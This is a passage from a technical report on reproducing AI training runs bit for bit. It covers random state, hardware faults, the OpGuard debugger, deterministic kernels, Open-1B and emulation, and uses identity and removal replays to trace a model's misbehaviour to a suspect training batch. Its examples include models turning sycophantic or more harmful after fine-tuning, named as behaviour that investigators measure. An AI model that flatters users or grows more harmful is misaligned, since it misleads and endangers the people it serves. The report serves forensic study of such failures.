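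The same seed may also give different random numbers on different hardware. According to PyTorch's documentation, results can differ between a CPU and a GPU even with identical seeds. They can also differ between two types of GPU if the program splits the random draws among more threads on a larger GPU, because a given position in the array may then receive a different draw.

### Randomness and decisions missing from the log

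Even on identical machines, a replay requires a record of every random draw and every human intervention in the original run. Ordinary training logs are kept mostly to track progress and leave out many of these.

| What the log may lack | How it changes the run | Can an investigator recover it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Random state on each device | Each GPU and each data-loading process may draw its own numbers | Yes, by rerunning from an earlier point with a known state. Rarely, if the seed came from the clock or the operating system |
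| Data order and packing (joining short texts to fill a row) | Both decide which examples share an optimizer step | Usually, if the data, code and seed survive. Not if the order depended on which process finished first |
| Dropout | It decides which parts of the network are off for each example | Yes, given each device's random state, the same kernels and the same GPU model |
| Restart on a different number of GPUs | It changes which GPU gets which examples and how gradients add up | Job records usually show the number of GPUs, but rarely the exact order of addition |
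| Skipped steps | The weights miss a change that the data order implies | The optimizer's counter may show how many, but finding out which ones takes a log or trial and error |
| Manual learning-rate changes | Every later step has a different size | Often, from charts, saved settings or messages, but the replay needs the exact value and step |
| Software upgrades | New versions may use other kernels or rounding | Yes, if the team kept the complete software, including drivers. Otherwise only in part |

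A single seed in a settings file is not enough to recover the random state. PyTorch's documentation lists separate generators for PyTorch, Python and NumPy, a numerical library, and states that data-loading processes need their own seeds. A replay from the middle of a run also requires the state each generator had reached by that point. In *OpGuard*, a paper on a debugging system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restore the random state on every GPU, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the counters that set the learning rate. In one failure they diagnosed, two variables had the same name, so resuming from a checkpoint reset the optimizer's step count to zero and the resumed run diverged from the original at its first step.

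The inputs can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one Llama model inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, as many as 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, but the cause was the changed date. A training program that formats conversations with such a template would produce different tokens on different days. The date is easy to recover, because file timestamps usually show when the program ran.

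Other gaps have to be filled by guessing, and an investigator can sometimes check the guesses. Suppose the engineers remember halving the learning rate at around step 40,000. The investigator can replay the run with the change at each nearby step and compare the losses with the logged ones. If the arithmetic is deterministic, a wrong guess should soon produce a mismatch, and the investigator can confirm the right one by matching a checkpoint saved after the change bit for bit. Without deterministic arithmetic, even the right guess gives losses slightly different from the logged ones, so it is much harder to identify.

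Many training programs automatically skip a step when the gradient is infinite or the loss suddenly rises. An identity replay skips the same steps because it reaches the same gradients and losses. A removal replay might skip other steps because its weights are different. As with the rules for leaving data out, the investigator must decide beforehand whether to follow the logged skips or let the program decide again.

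### Hardware faults

A replay from a complete log repeats the same calculations, but it cannot reproduce a mistake that the original hardware made in them. In silent data corruption, a device computes a wrong result and reports no error. Checks on a GPU's memory don't catch this when the fault is in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. They replayed the training work that had first raised suspicion and counted how often the error recurred. Some GPUs failed in every replay, and the lowest failure rate was 0.000001% of replays. The errors often depended on the data. For example, one GPU gave wrong results in 32-bit matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

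In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six had a sudden jump in the loss, at varying steps, while others trained normally. A defective GPU caused the jumps. If someone had removed a suspect batch in the third run, which had no jump, they could easily have blamed the batch.

Such faults are likely in large training runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, or about one incident per two million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only faults that the monitoring system caught. GPUs also deteriorate with use. In ByteDance's clusters, about 40% of defects appeared around a year after installation, so a GPU that worked correctly in the original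 run may be faulty by the time of the replay.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent data corruption. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the result, faults can make the weights drift badly while the loss seems unaffected.

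If a fault occurred after the chosen checkpoint, an identity replay on healthy GPUs will not match the original model, however detailed the log is. The investigator can still compare an identity replay with a removal replay, both on healthy hardware, to measure what the suspect batch would have done in a run without the fault. But the misbehaving model came from the run with the fault, so the investigator must check that the identity replay produces the same bad behavior. A fault before the checkpoint is less of a problem, because the saved weights already include its effects and both replays start from them.

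The defective GPU's errors depend on the data, so if the replays ran on that GPU, removing the batch could change when it fails. The difference between the models would then include the effect of those errors.

### Finding the first mismatch with OpGuard

Software faults can be equally hard to trace. ByteDance was training a model on images and text with about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, an alert flagged an abnormal gradient size. Engineers spent five days rerunning the job, switching features off and replacing kernels, without finding the cause.

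The cause was a race condition, a bug that makes the result depend on which of two operations finishes first. It had been in PyTorch for seven years, in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Certain rare patterns of tokens made the kernel corrupt a few rows of the gradient on one GPU. Zhou and colleagues compared the run with a correct one. The losses were still identical at step 3,080, because the model computes its loss before its gradients, but they differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081.

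OpGuard finds such faults by comparing a suspect run with a reference run, usually from the same checkpoint. It first fixes the seeds, data order, library kernels and communication order. It then runs both programs for a few steps to find operations they share, such as a normalization or an attention block. During the main runs, it computes a 32-bit fingerprint of each tensor (an array of numbers) that enters or leaves one of these operations. Afterwards, it matches the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for small changes in the order of operations, and reports the first pair that differs.

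Engineers can concentrate on the operation that produced the first wrong tensor, since later tensors may differ only because they depend on it. An early version of OpGuard pointed to the operation that read the corrupted embeddings rather than the kernel that had corrupted them. This was close enough for the engineers to find the kernel with a couple of quick tests. They estimate that diagnosing the bug with OpGuard took 15 minutes.

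The fingerprint combines all the bits of a tensor so that flipping any one of them changes the result. It cannot detect some other changes, such as swapping two rows. That is acceptable for debugging, but the SHA-256 hashes in Abdullah X's procedure are a better test of whether two final models are identical.

ByteDance's engineers have used OpGuard to diagnose 20 production failures, including these five:

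| Cause | First tensor to differ | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition in the embedding kernel | Embedding gradient | 3,080 |
| Validation overwrote tensors that training used again | Weights for the next step | 1 |
| Different network layout | Gradient sum across GPUs | 1 |
| Faulty hardware flipped a bit that assigned a token to part of the network | Assignment table | 4,232 |
| Resuming from a checkpoint reset the optimizer's step count | Optimizer step count | 1 |

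Thirteen of the 20 problems appeared at the first step, so a short test of a replay system can find most of them. But four first appeared between steps 220 and 4,955, and the 100-step check in the first version of Abdullah X's study would have missed them. A short test therefore cannot replace an identity replay of the whole period under investigation.

OpGuard also has a mode that checks for silent data corruption while training continues. It has found more than 21 cases, including 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks. ByteDance uses it together with Zheng and colleagues' system, which has identified 40 defective GPUs, so the two counts may overlap.

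Zhou and colleagues found that the range of runs they could align bit for bit was "much broader than expected". The engineers had thought runs would diverge too quickly for this kind of comparison. Of the reference runs for the 20 failures, nine repeated the same program, five changed a setting, two used an earlier version of the code, and four used a different training system with more than 10,000 lines of different code.

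Exact replay works because most of the computation in training is a fixed series of operations on data that the engineers can supply again. Two programs may divide an operation into different kernels and still produce the same tensor, provided they round and add in the same way. When the tensors don't match, there is usually a specific cause to find, so exact replay looks more practical than the long list of possible differences might suggest.

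However, OpGuard only needs two runs to match until a bug appears, whereas an identity replay must match through to the final weights. Its comparison also requires both runs to use the same rules for rounding and for adding gradients across GPUs, which may not be possible on different hardware. Even a replay on fewer machines with the same hardware can mislead. In one case, a failure on 1,024 machines did not recur when engineers replayed the job on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

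## Making training repeat bit for bit, and what it costs

Deterministic training gives the same bits every time it runs on the same machines with the same software. Training that is reproducible across hardware also gives the same bits on different kinds of machine, such as two generations of GPU. An investigator who still has the original cluster needs only determinism, but if the company has replaced the cluster, the replay has to be reproducible across hardware, which usually slows training much more. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the reported slowdowns of earlier systems, including EasyScale, which adds less than 1% to training time when all the GPUs are of one type and 236% when the types differ.

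### Deterministic training on the same machines

Engineers make training deterministic by removing the sources of variation. They choose kernels that add in a fixed order, turn off the automatic search for the fastest kernel, and fix how GPUs combine gradients. They also keep the software and the number of GPUs the same, and set the random seeds at known points. Abdullah X sets them before every microbatch.

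AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists the settings that make training repeat bit for bit in Primus, the company's training software. They make the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, forbid atomic additions in matrix multiplication, and turn off kernel tuning and the compiler that merges operations to save time. Each setting slows training somewhat, and AMD recommends them for debugging rather than for production training.

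A deterministic mode can also fail to cover some kernels. AMD found that DeepSeek-V4, a large open-weight model, still ran its own kernels with the mode on, and that two groups of them made the gradients vary between runs. The configuration that repeated exactly stores an attention score for every pair of tokens, so it fits in memory only with short texts. AMD also judged exactness by comparing the losses of two runs, which is a weaker test than hashing the weights, because ByteDance's embedding bug corrupted the gradient without changing the loss at that step.

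*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a similar gap in PyTorch's deterministic mode. When researchers ran a language model twice on an Nvidia GH200, its outputs matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, and turning on deterministic mode did not help. They traced the problem to an attention kernel in one of Nvidia's libraries. When they disabled that kernel, every position matched and the model ran no slower.

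Fixing the software means keeping the same kernel libraries and GPU driver, as well as the same training code. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that major updates to kernel libraries changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while minor firmware differences left its outputs unchanged. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unedited program.

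Teams that write their own kernels can avoid most of the slowdown. DeepSeek's engineers replaced Nvidia's matrix library with their own and removed the atomic additions from their gradient computation. Each of the GPU's processors adds into a separate buffer, and the program sums the buffers in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" for the deterministic kernels. In the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, determinism slows training by 2% with Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for large models.

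### Speeding up deterministic attention

Making training deterministic usually slows the backward pass of attention more than any other operation. Attention lets each token in a language model draw on other tokens, and the backward pass computes its gradients. Other operations, such as matrix multiplication, slow down less. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a matrix multiplication varies between runs only if several processors share the work of a single sum, and large training batches usually keep a GPU busy without splitting sums.

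Attention compares a query from each token with keys and values from the others. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, gives each processor on the GPU a block of keys and values. The gradients for that block add up inside one processor, but each query's gradient combines contributions from every processor. The fast version uses atomic additions for this. The deterministic version makes the processors add in a fixed order, so some of them have to wait. This lowers the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

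Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by changing the order of the work. If all the processors begin with the same block of queries, they all finish their first contributions to the same gradient together and have to queue. In their schedule, each processor starts with a different block. With four processors and four blocks of queries, it looks like this:

| Processor | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
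|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 |
| 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 |
| 3 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |

No two processors work on the same block at the same time, and they add to each block in a fixed order. Block 0, for instance, always receives contributions from processors 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

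In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so some processors have much more work than others. Two other schedules deal with this. One handles the queries in reverse order, and the other pairs the longest tasks with the shortest. In a simplified model with n processors and m attention heads (separate copies of the operation), where a block takes time c to compute and r to add, the original and the best possible schedules take about

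$$mn(c+r) + (n-1)r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}.$$

For large m and n, the second is about half the first. The measured gain is smaller, at most 1.28 times the original throughput, because the model leaves out the time processors spend signaling to each other and the limited fast memory each one has. Even if the largest gain applied to the worst case, deterministic attention would run this pass at about 80% of the nondeterministic version's speed.

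The new schedules speed up training as a whole only modestly, because attention is only part of the computation. For three language models, they made a complete transformer block, the unit that such models repeat, 2–10% faster than the old deterministic version did. The average gain across all the models tested was about 5%, which the researchers say matches their experience on thousands of GPUs.

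### From Verde to Open-1B

Much of the work on reproducibility across hardware comes from Gensyn, a company that wants people to be able to check training done by strangers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disputes between two providers who trained the same model and got different results. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the interval in which the runs diverged. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the divergence to a single step. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training. An investigator whose identity replay fails could find the fault in the same way if the original run saved enough hashes.

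The scheme works only if honest providers with different GPUs get identical bits, so Gensyn built a library called RepOps. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum,

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

RepOps computes different entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one after another, in order of the summation index k. The first version handled only 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. It increased training time for a one-billion-weight Llama model by 67% on an A100 and 374% on the older T4.

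In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a cluster. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. They designed the run so that anyone could repeat one of its 80,957 optimizer steps on a single device, including a Mac or a consumer GPU.

The first step is to make the arithmetic identical on every machine. RepOps does this by fixing the order of every sum and always rounding the result of a multiplication before the addition that follows it. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine because Apple's GPUs do so by default, following the general rule of matching the least capable machine in the set.

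Random numbers come from a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. The result is therefore the same regardless of which device computes it or how many numbers that device has already computed. In a removal replay, this would keep the remaining examples' random numbers the same without Abdullah X's resets, as long as those examples keep their positions. Open-1B uses no dropout, so its run did not test this.

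The order of the data doesn't depend on the cluster either. The program joins all the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens before assigning them to GPUs. With 48 GPUs, windows 0, 48 and 96 go to GPU 0, windows 1, 49 and 97 go to GPU 1, and so on. With 24 GPUs, the assignment would change, but each step would still use the same windows. A removal replay would have to keep these windows and give the suspect tokens zero weight, because deleting a document from the stream would repack everything after it.

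The last part is the sum of the gradients. For most of the run, each GPU processed six microbatches per step. The eight GPUs in a machine then added their gradients in numerical order. The six machines combined their totals in an all-reduce, the operation that leaves every machine with the same overall sum. If g₁ to g₆ are the machines' totals, the order is

$$\big((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)\big)+(g_5+g_6).$$

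To get an average, the program multiplies by a stored reciprocal instead of dividing, because CPUs and Nvidia GPUs can round a division differently.

To replay a step, a single device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It computes the gradients of the six microbatches that belonged to GPU 0 and adds them up.
2. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total. After the eighth, it averages the total and stores it as the first machine's gradient.
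3. It repeats this for the other five machines, combining their gradients in the order above as soon as each pair is ready.
4. After the 48th GPU, it averages the result and applies the optimizer.

By combining pairs early, the device avoids having to store all the machines' gradients at once. The replay is slow, though. At the speed measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and other supported devices may take much longer.

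The replay still has to follow the layout of the original cluster. The number of GPUs doesn't affect the stream of data, but it does change how the additions are grouped, so a replay on 24 GPUs would have to group them as the original 48 did. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B study reports no replay on a different number of devices. During the run, engineers did check repeatability on the same cluster by restarting several times from earlier checkpoints and comparing the hashes of the repeated steps.

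### What Open-1B's exactness cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model. The percentages are shares of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed.

| | Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | Reproducible, bf16 | Reproducible, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 40.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Tokens per second | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| Six machines | 26.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
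| Tokens per second | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

Open-1B's training used int8, which represents most of the numbers in matrix multiplications as 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so the order of addition doesn't change the result, and the GPU's tensor cores can do this arithmetic quickly. The int8 version was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed mainly because a slow network held PyTorch back, so a faster network would probably widen it.

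A deterministic all-reduce also takes longer. On six machines, Nvidia's version took 0.8 seconds for a test-sized block of gradients, and the deterministic version took 2.8 seconds. The difference was much smaller on two or four machines, because the deterministic version adds gradients in pairs, which works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

Computing hashes took about 6 more seconds per step, about a fifth of the running time on six machines. With hashing, Open-1B trained 6.7 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch. But a replay doesn't need a hash after every step. Hashing once every 100 steps would add only 0.06 seconds per step on average and would still show roughly where two runs diverged.

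Using int8 also affected the model's loss, which had drifted about 0.2 from the bf16 version's by the end of training. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Gensyn expects many volunteers to check individual steps, since repeating the whole run on one device is impractical. They can work in parallel because a checkpoint is published every 100 steps, and each one is a known starting point. A removal replay can't be divided this way because the weights differ from the published ones once the suspect batch is left out, so each later step has to wait for the one before it. At the one-machine speed, replaying all of Open-1B's training on a single H100 would take about 2.4 years. An investigator therefore needs a cluster, although one device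 is enough to check individual steps.

### Making the order of addition irrelevant

Training can be reproducible without Open-1B's slowdown. A program can also add numbers exactly, without rounding along the way, so that the order of addition doesn't change the result.

Rhyner and colleagues apply this to MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. Before scaling, the largest number it can store is 6 and the smallest step between numbers is 0.5. In units of 0.5, every number is an integer no larger than 12, so every product is at most 144. A 32-bit floating-point total can hold every integer up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so it could hold the sum of more than 116,000 of the largest products without rounding if all the blocks had the same scale.

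In practice, blocks have different scales. The program runs a quick check of whether the sum of the products' absolute values, measured in the smallest unit, is below 2²⁴. If it is, no order of addition can cause rounding, so the program keeps the GPU's ordinary result. Otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. In a test on an eight-billion-weight model, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs. Attention and most of the multiplications that produce weight gradients go straight to the exact method because they rarely pass the check.

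The system gave identical weights and optimizer states on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 over 200 steps. On the AMD GPUs, they also stayed identical when the researchers changed how the work was divided. Exact reproduction made each step take 11.8–60.5% longer at the larger input sizes and up to 77.3% longer at smaller ones. This slowdown is far smaller than that of Open-1B's method, but the system works only for MXFP4 and was tested for only 200 steps.

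Integer addition can also make results independent of how GPUs split a sum. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) convert partial results to integers before combining them, so that a model's text generator and its training program compute identical probabilities. Each step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified software, whereas forcing both programs to add in one agreed order could reduce training throughput by up to 91%. This is further evidence that most of the slowdown from making training repeatable comes from imposing an order. The system handles differences in how the work is divided, but not differences between types of GPU.

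### Imitating the original GPU

Another approach is to train at normal speed and emulate the original hardware during replay. Badash and colleagues built a tensor-core emulator that requires no change to the original run's kernels. It covers Nvidia's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper GPUs and several 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

The emulator is still too slow for a replay. It took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 at its peak bf16 speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds, so the emulator is hundreds of thousands of times slower. A GPU version should be much faster, but the researchers leave that to future work. They have also not yet built the emulator into a complete model or extended it to attention.

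An emulator must also divide each multiplication among tensor-core instructions the same way the original software did, and Nvidia does not fully disclose how that is done. Yang and colleagues worked this out for cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard matrix library, on the H100, GB200 and GB300. They wrote replacement kernels and compared them with the library on 110,813 random matrix shapes on a GB300. All but 60 matched on every input, and the exceptions came from a bug in cuBLAS that left out the end of some very long sums. The order of additions depends on the GPU, the library version and the matrix shape, so a replay log should record all three. These two projects cover most of what an emulator would need for matrix multiplication on an H100. For attention, Yang and colleagues give only a theoretical description.

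No emulator can recover the order of atomic additions, so the original run still has to be deterministic on its own hardware.

One compromise is to compute in higher precision, round the results, and record the rounding decisions that another GPU might make differently. Arun and colleagues attribute this method to Srivastava and colleagues (2024). It makes the original run take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and for a model with 1.5 billion weights, the record grows by 18 megabytes per step. At that rate, the record for a run as long as Open-1B's would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

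### A permanent cost for an occasional replay

Repeatable training takes extra compute at every step, but the developer may never need a replay. Suppose a year of updates would take 100 units of compute at ordinary speed, and an investigator later runs an identity replay and a removal replay of the last quarter.

| Slowdown from exactness | Extra cost of the year's training | Cost of the two replays |
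|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in Megatron Core | 2 | 51 |
| 60%, near the top of CertiSum's main range | 60 | 80 |
| 5.2 times, as in Open-1B | 420 | 260 |

Determinism is worth a 2% overhead even if an investigation is unlikely. It is also useful right away, because engineers can repeat a failed step to find a software bug or a faulty GPU. DeepSeek trains deterministically while AMD advises against it in production, possibly because DeepSeek wrote fast deterministic kernels, whereas AMD's deterministic mode mostly turns optimizations off.

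Attribution alone is a poor reason to accept overhead as high as Open-1B's. The extra 420 units would be enough for 16 ordinary retrainings of that quarter, eight with the suspect batch and eight without. Those runs would measure the batch's typical effect rather than its effect on the particular model that misbehaved, but most developers would probably learn more from them. Open-1B's method makes more sense for its original purpose, letting outsiders verify a model without trusting its developer.

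Emulation would be preferable because almost all of the extra work would fall on the replay, which is rarely needed, but it isn't ready. For now, the best option is deterministic training on one type of GPU, with some of those GPUs kept in working order after the cluster is replaced. A smaller group of them could imitate the original layout, as Open-1B's replay does, but would take longer. This would be harder for the largest models, because their developers also split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, and the replay would have to imitate those splits too.

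## What the difference between two replayed models shows

Suppose an identity replay reproduces a misbehaving model bit for bit, and a removal replay from the same checkpoint produces a model that behaves well. Since nothing else differed between the runs, removing the batch caused the change. But the batch's content may have mattered little, because training can amplify very small differences, and removing another batch of the same size might also have produced a well-behaved model. When Speck and Shepard inserted single passages into GPT-2's training data, the final weights moved about equally far whether the passage contained facts or random characters.

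### How small changes grow

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation between trained models. For each source, they trained 100 small image classifiers, varying that source and fixing the others. Two models that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images. The figure was almost the same when only the data order changed, when only the GPU kernels were nondeterministic, and when everything varied at once.

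One experiment fixed every seed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. In one pair of models trained this way, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. Both models finished at about 90% accuracy, but over many runs this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation in the final models as changing all the seeds. A small language model gave similar results. The final models varied less when the runs stayed identical for longer before the randomness began, but the decline was gradual, and starting the randomness after 50 of the 500 passes made little difference.

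A removal replay always changes the weights, so this kind of amplification can affect it too. But these models started from random weights, whereas a model that developers update after release has already been trained extensively. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same batches with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the two networks to different solutions, while the same change later did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones.

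Sensitivity declined faster in these runs than in Summers and Dinneen's, probably because Kwok and colleagues made only one change, while Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving new randomness until the end. A replay that removes a suspect batch is closer to the single change if the batch fills only a few optimizer steps. Pre-training does not guarantee stability. Kwok and colleagues found that stability differed greatly between tasks, and in some cases a language model with more pre-training was less stable during fine-tuning.

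How far two runs diverge also depends on the checkpoint where they split. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At several checkpoints they made a copy, changed its weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued both versions on the same batches. The table shows how far the two versions had diverged 1,000 steps later.

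| | Change at step 2,000 | Change at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the most likely next token differed | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Generated texts that were identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers that were the same | 87% | 99% |

The average loss on held-out text still differed by at most 0.06, because for many of the changed predictions the model had rated two tokens almost equally likely. In one comparison, accuracy on a physical reasoning test also stayed at 56.0% even though 28 of the 200 answers changed. Generated text is much more sensitive, since one different token alters the context for all the tokens that follow. An investigator who compares two replayed models on a handful of generated answers will therefore see many differences that have no particular connection to the suspect batch.

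The timing of sensitive checkpoints varied between runs. In three runs with different seeds, Liu and colleagues selected a sensitive checkpoint at step 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500, and a stable one at step 4,000 or 5,000. Small changes to Adam's running averages had about as much effect as changes to the weights. OLMo-1B, an open model that was already pre-trained, was much more stable. After 1,000 more steps, 2.3% of its top predictions differed, but more than a third of its generated texts did.

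For fine-tuning, the evidence comes mostly from runs with different seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar check on a fine-tuned language model. The variation between seeds was about twice the usually quoted error bar, which covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions.

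An investigator can check for accidental effects by running extra removal replays, for example ten, from the same checkpoint, each leaving out a different random batch of the same size from a similar point in training. If the bad behavior remains in all ten and disappears only when the suspect batch is removed, the content of that batch probably matters. If the behavior disappears in six of the ten, the suspect batch did affect this model, but so did most of the other data, and the investigator should not expect screening out similar examples to prevent the behavior in future.

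### One model or the average over many

An investigator may want to know what a suspect batch did to the particular model that misbehaved, or what such a batch does on average over many seeds.

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two by splitting the error of a prediction. Let f be some measurement of a model trained without certain data, which varies with the seed, and let f̂ be a prediction of it. The average squared error over seeds is

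$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Suppose that models trained without the batch have an average flattery score of 40, with a standard deviation of 3 between seeds, and that someone predicts a score of 42 for one of them. The expected squared error is 2² + 3² = 13. A better method could eliminate the 4, but no method that uses only the data can eliminate the 9, which comes from variation between seeds. An exact replay eliminates it by keeping the original seeds.

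They favor the single-model question because people often want to know about one specific model. Someone who can answer it for any seed can also average the answers to get the typical effect, but the typical effect doesn't show what happened in one run.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying the whole range of possible outcomes. It treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models, which the training data determine. Removing an example changes that distribution. Ways to measure the change include the shift in the average output, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

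These measures can rank the importance of examples differently. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing another had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable between runs. Removing certain images of handwritten digits also greatly changed the variance and hardly changed the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

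This is important for rare failures. For example, a model might become sycophantic in one training run out of 20 without a certain batch and in six out of 20 with it. A single pair of replays could easily show no sycophancy in either model, even though the batch makes sycophancy six times as likely. The average sycophancy score might not look alarming either, because most runs turn out well with or without the batch.

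The single-model question is a sensible starting point for explaining an incident, and answering it takes only one removal replay once the identity replay has succeeded. One pair of replays, even if both are exact, is weak evidence for deciding whether to keep using a data source, because that decision affects models that don't exist yet.

### Evidence that removal effects can be regular

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses a very simple formula that often predicts well what happens when data are removed, which would be impossible if training amplified every change unpredictably. The method multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, which is 1 for an ordinary example and 0 for a removed one. It then computes how fast the final model's output changes with each weight. Together, these rates form the metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training run. To predict the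 effect of a removal, MAGIC adds up the rates of the removed examples.

The one-weight model from the start of this report, which moves halfway to each data point, shows how to compute the rates by working backward from the last step.

| Data point | w before the step | Effect of w after the step on final w | Rate for this data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 6.25 | 1 | ½ × (4 − 6.25) × 1 = −1.125 |
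| 10 (suspect) | 2.5 | ½ | ½ × (10 − 2.5) × ½ = 1.875 |
| 4 | 1 | ¼ | ½ × (4 − 1) × ¼ = 0.375 |
| 2 (first) | 0 | ⅛ | ½ × (2 − 0) × ⅛ = 0.125 |

One backward pass gives all four rates, and here each equals the exact effect of its data point, including the 1.875 that the removal replay found for the suspect. Adding the effects of several data points gives only an approximate combined effect. For the suspect and the 4 before it, MAGIC would predict 2.25. Training without either gives a final weight of 2.5 instead of 5.125, so the true combined effect is 2.625. The two data points interact because removing the 4 lowers the weight from which the model moves toward 10.

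The backward pass needs the state of the model before every step, in reverse order. Saving all these states takes too much storage for a large model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and rebuilds the others by deterministic replay:

1. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each.
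2. It replays the last segment, divides it in the same way, and continues until it has k consecutive states in memory.
3. It differentiates backward through those states, deletes them, and rebuilds the stretch before them.

For a run of T steps, this method requires storing roughly k log_k T states and doing 1 + log_k T runs of training, not counting the differentiation. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 states instead of 1,024, and three runs. Training must be deterministic, or the rebuilt states would differ from those of the original run. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method outside language models, to measure how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's final behavior.

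When 1% of the data was removed, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the true losses was 0.96 for the image classifier mentioned earlier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20%, as expected from a method that ignores interactions. In these experiments, the removal effects in individual models were close to a sum of small, predictable contributions. This is a strong result, because those effects could have been mostly accidental.

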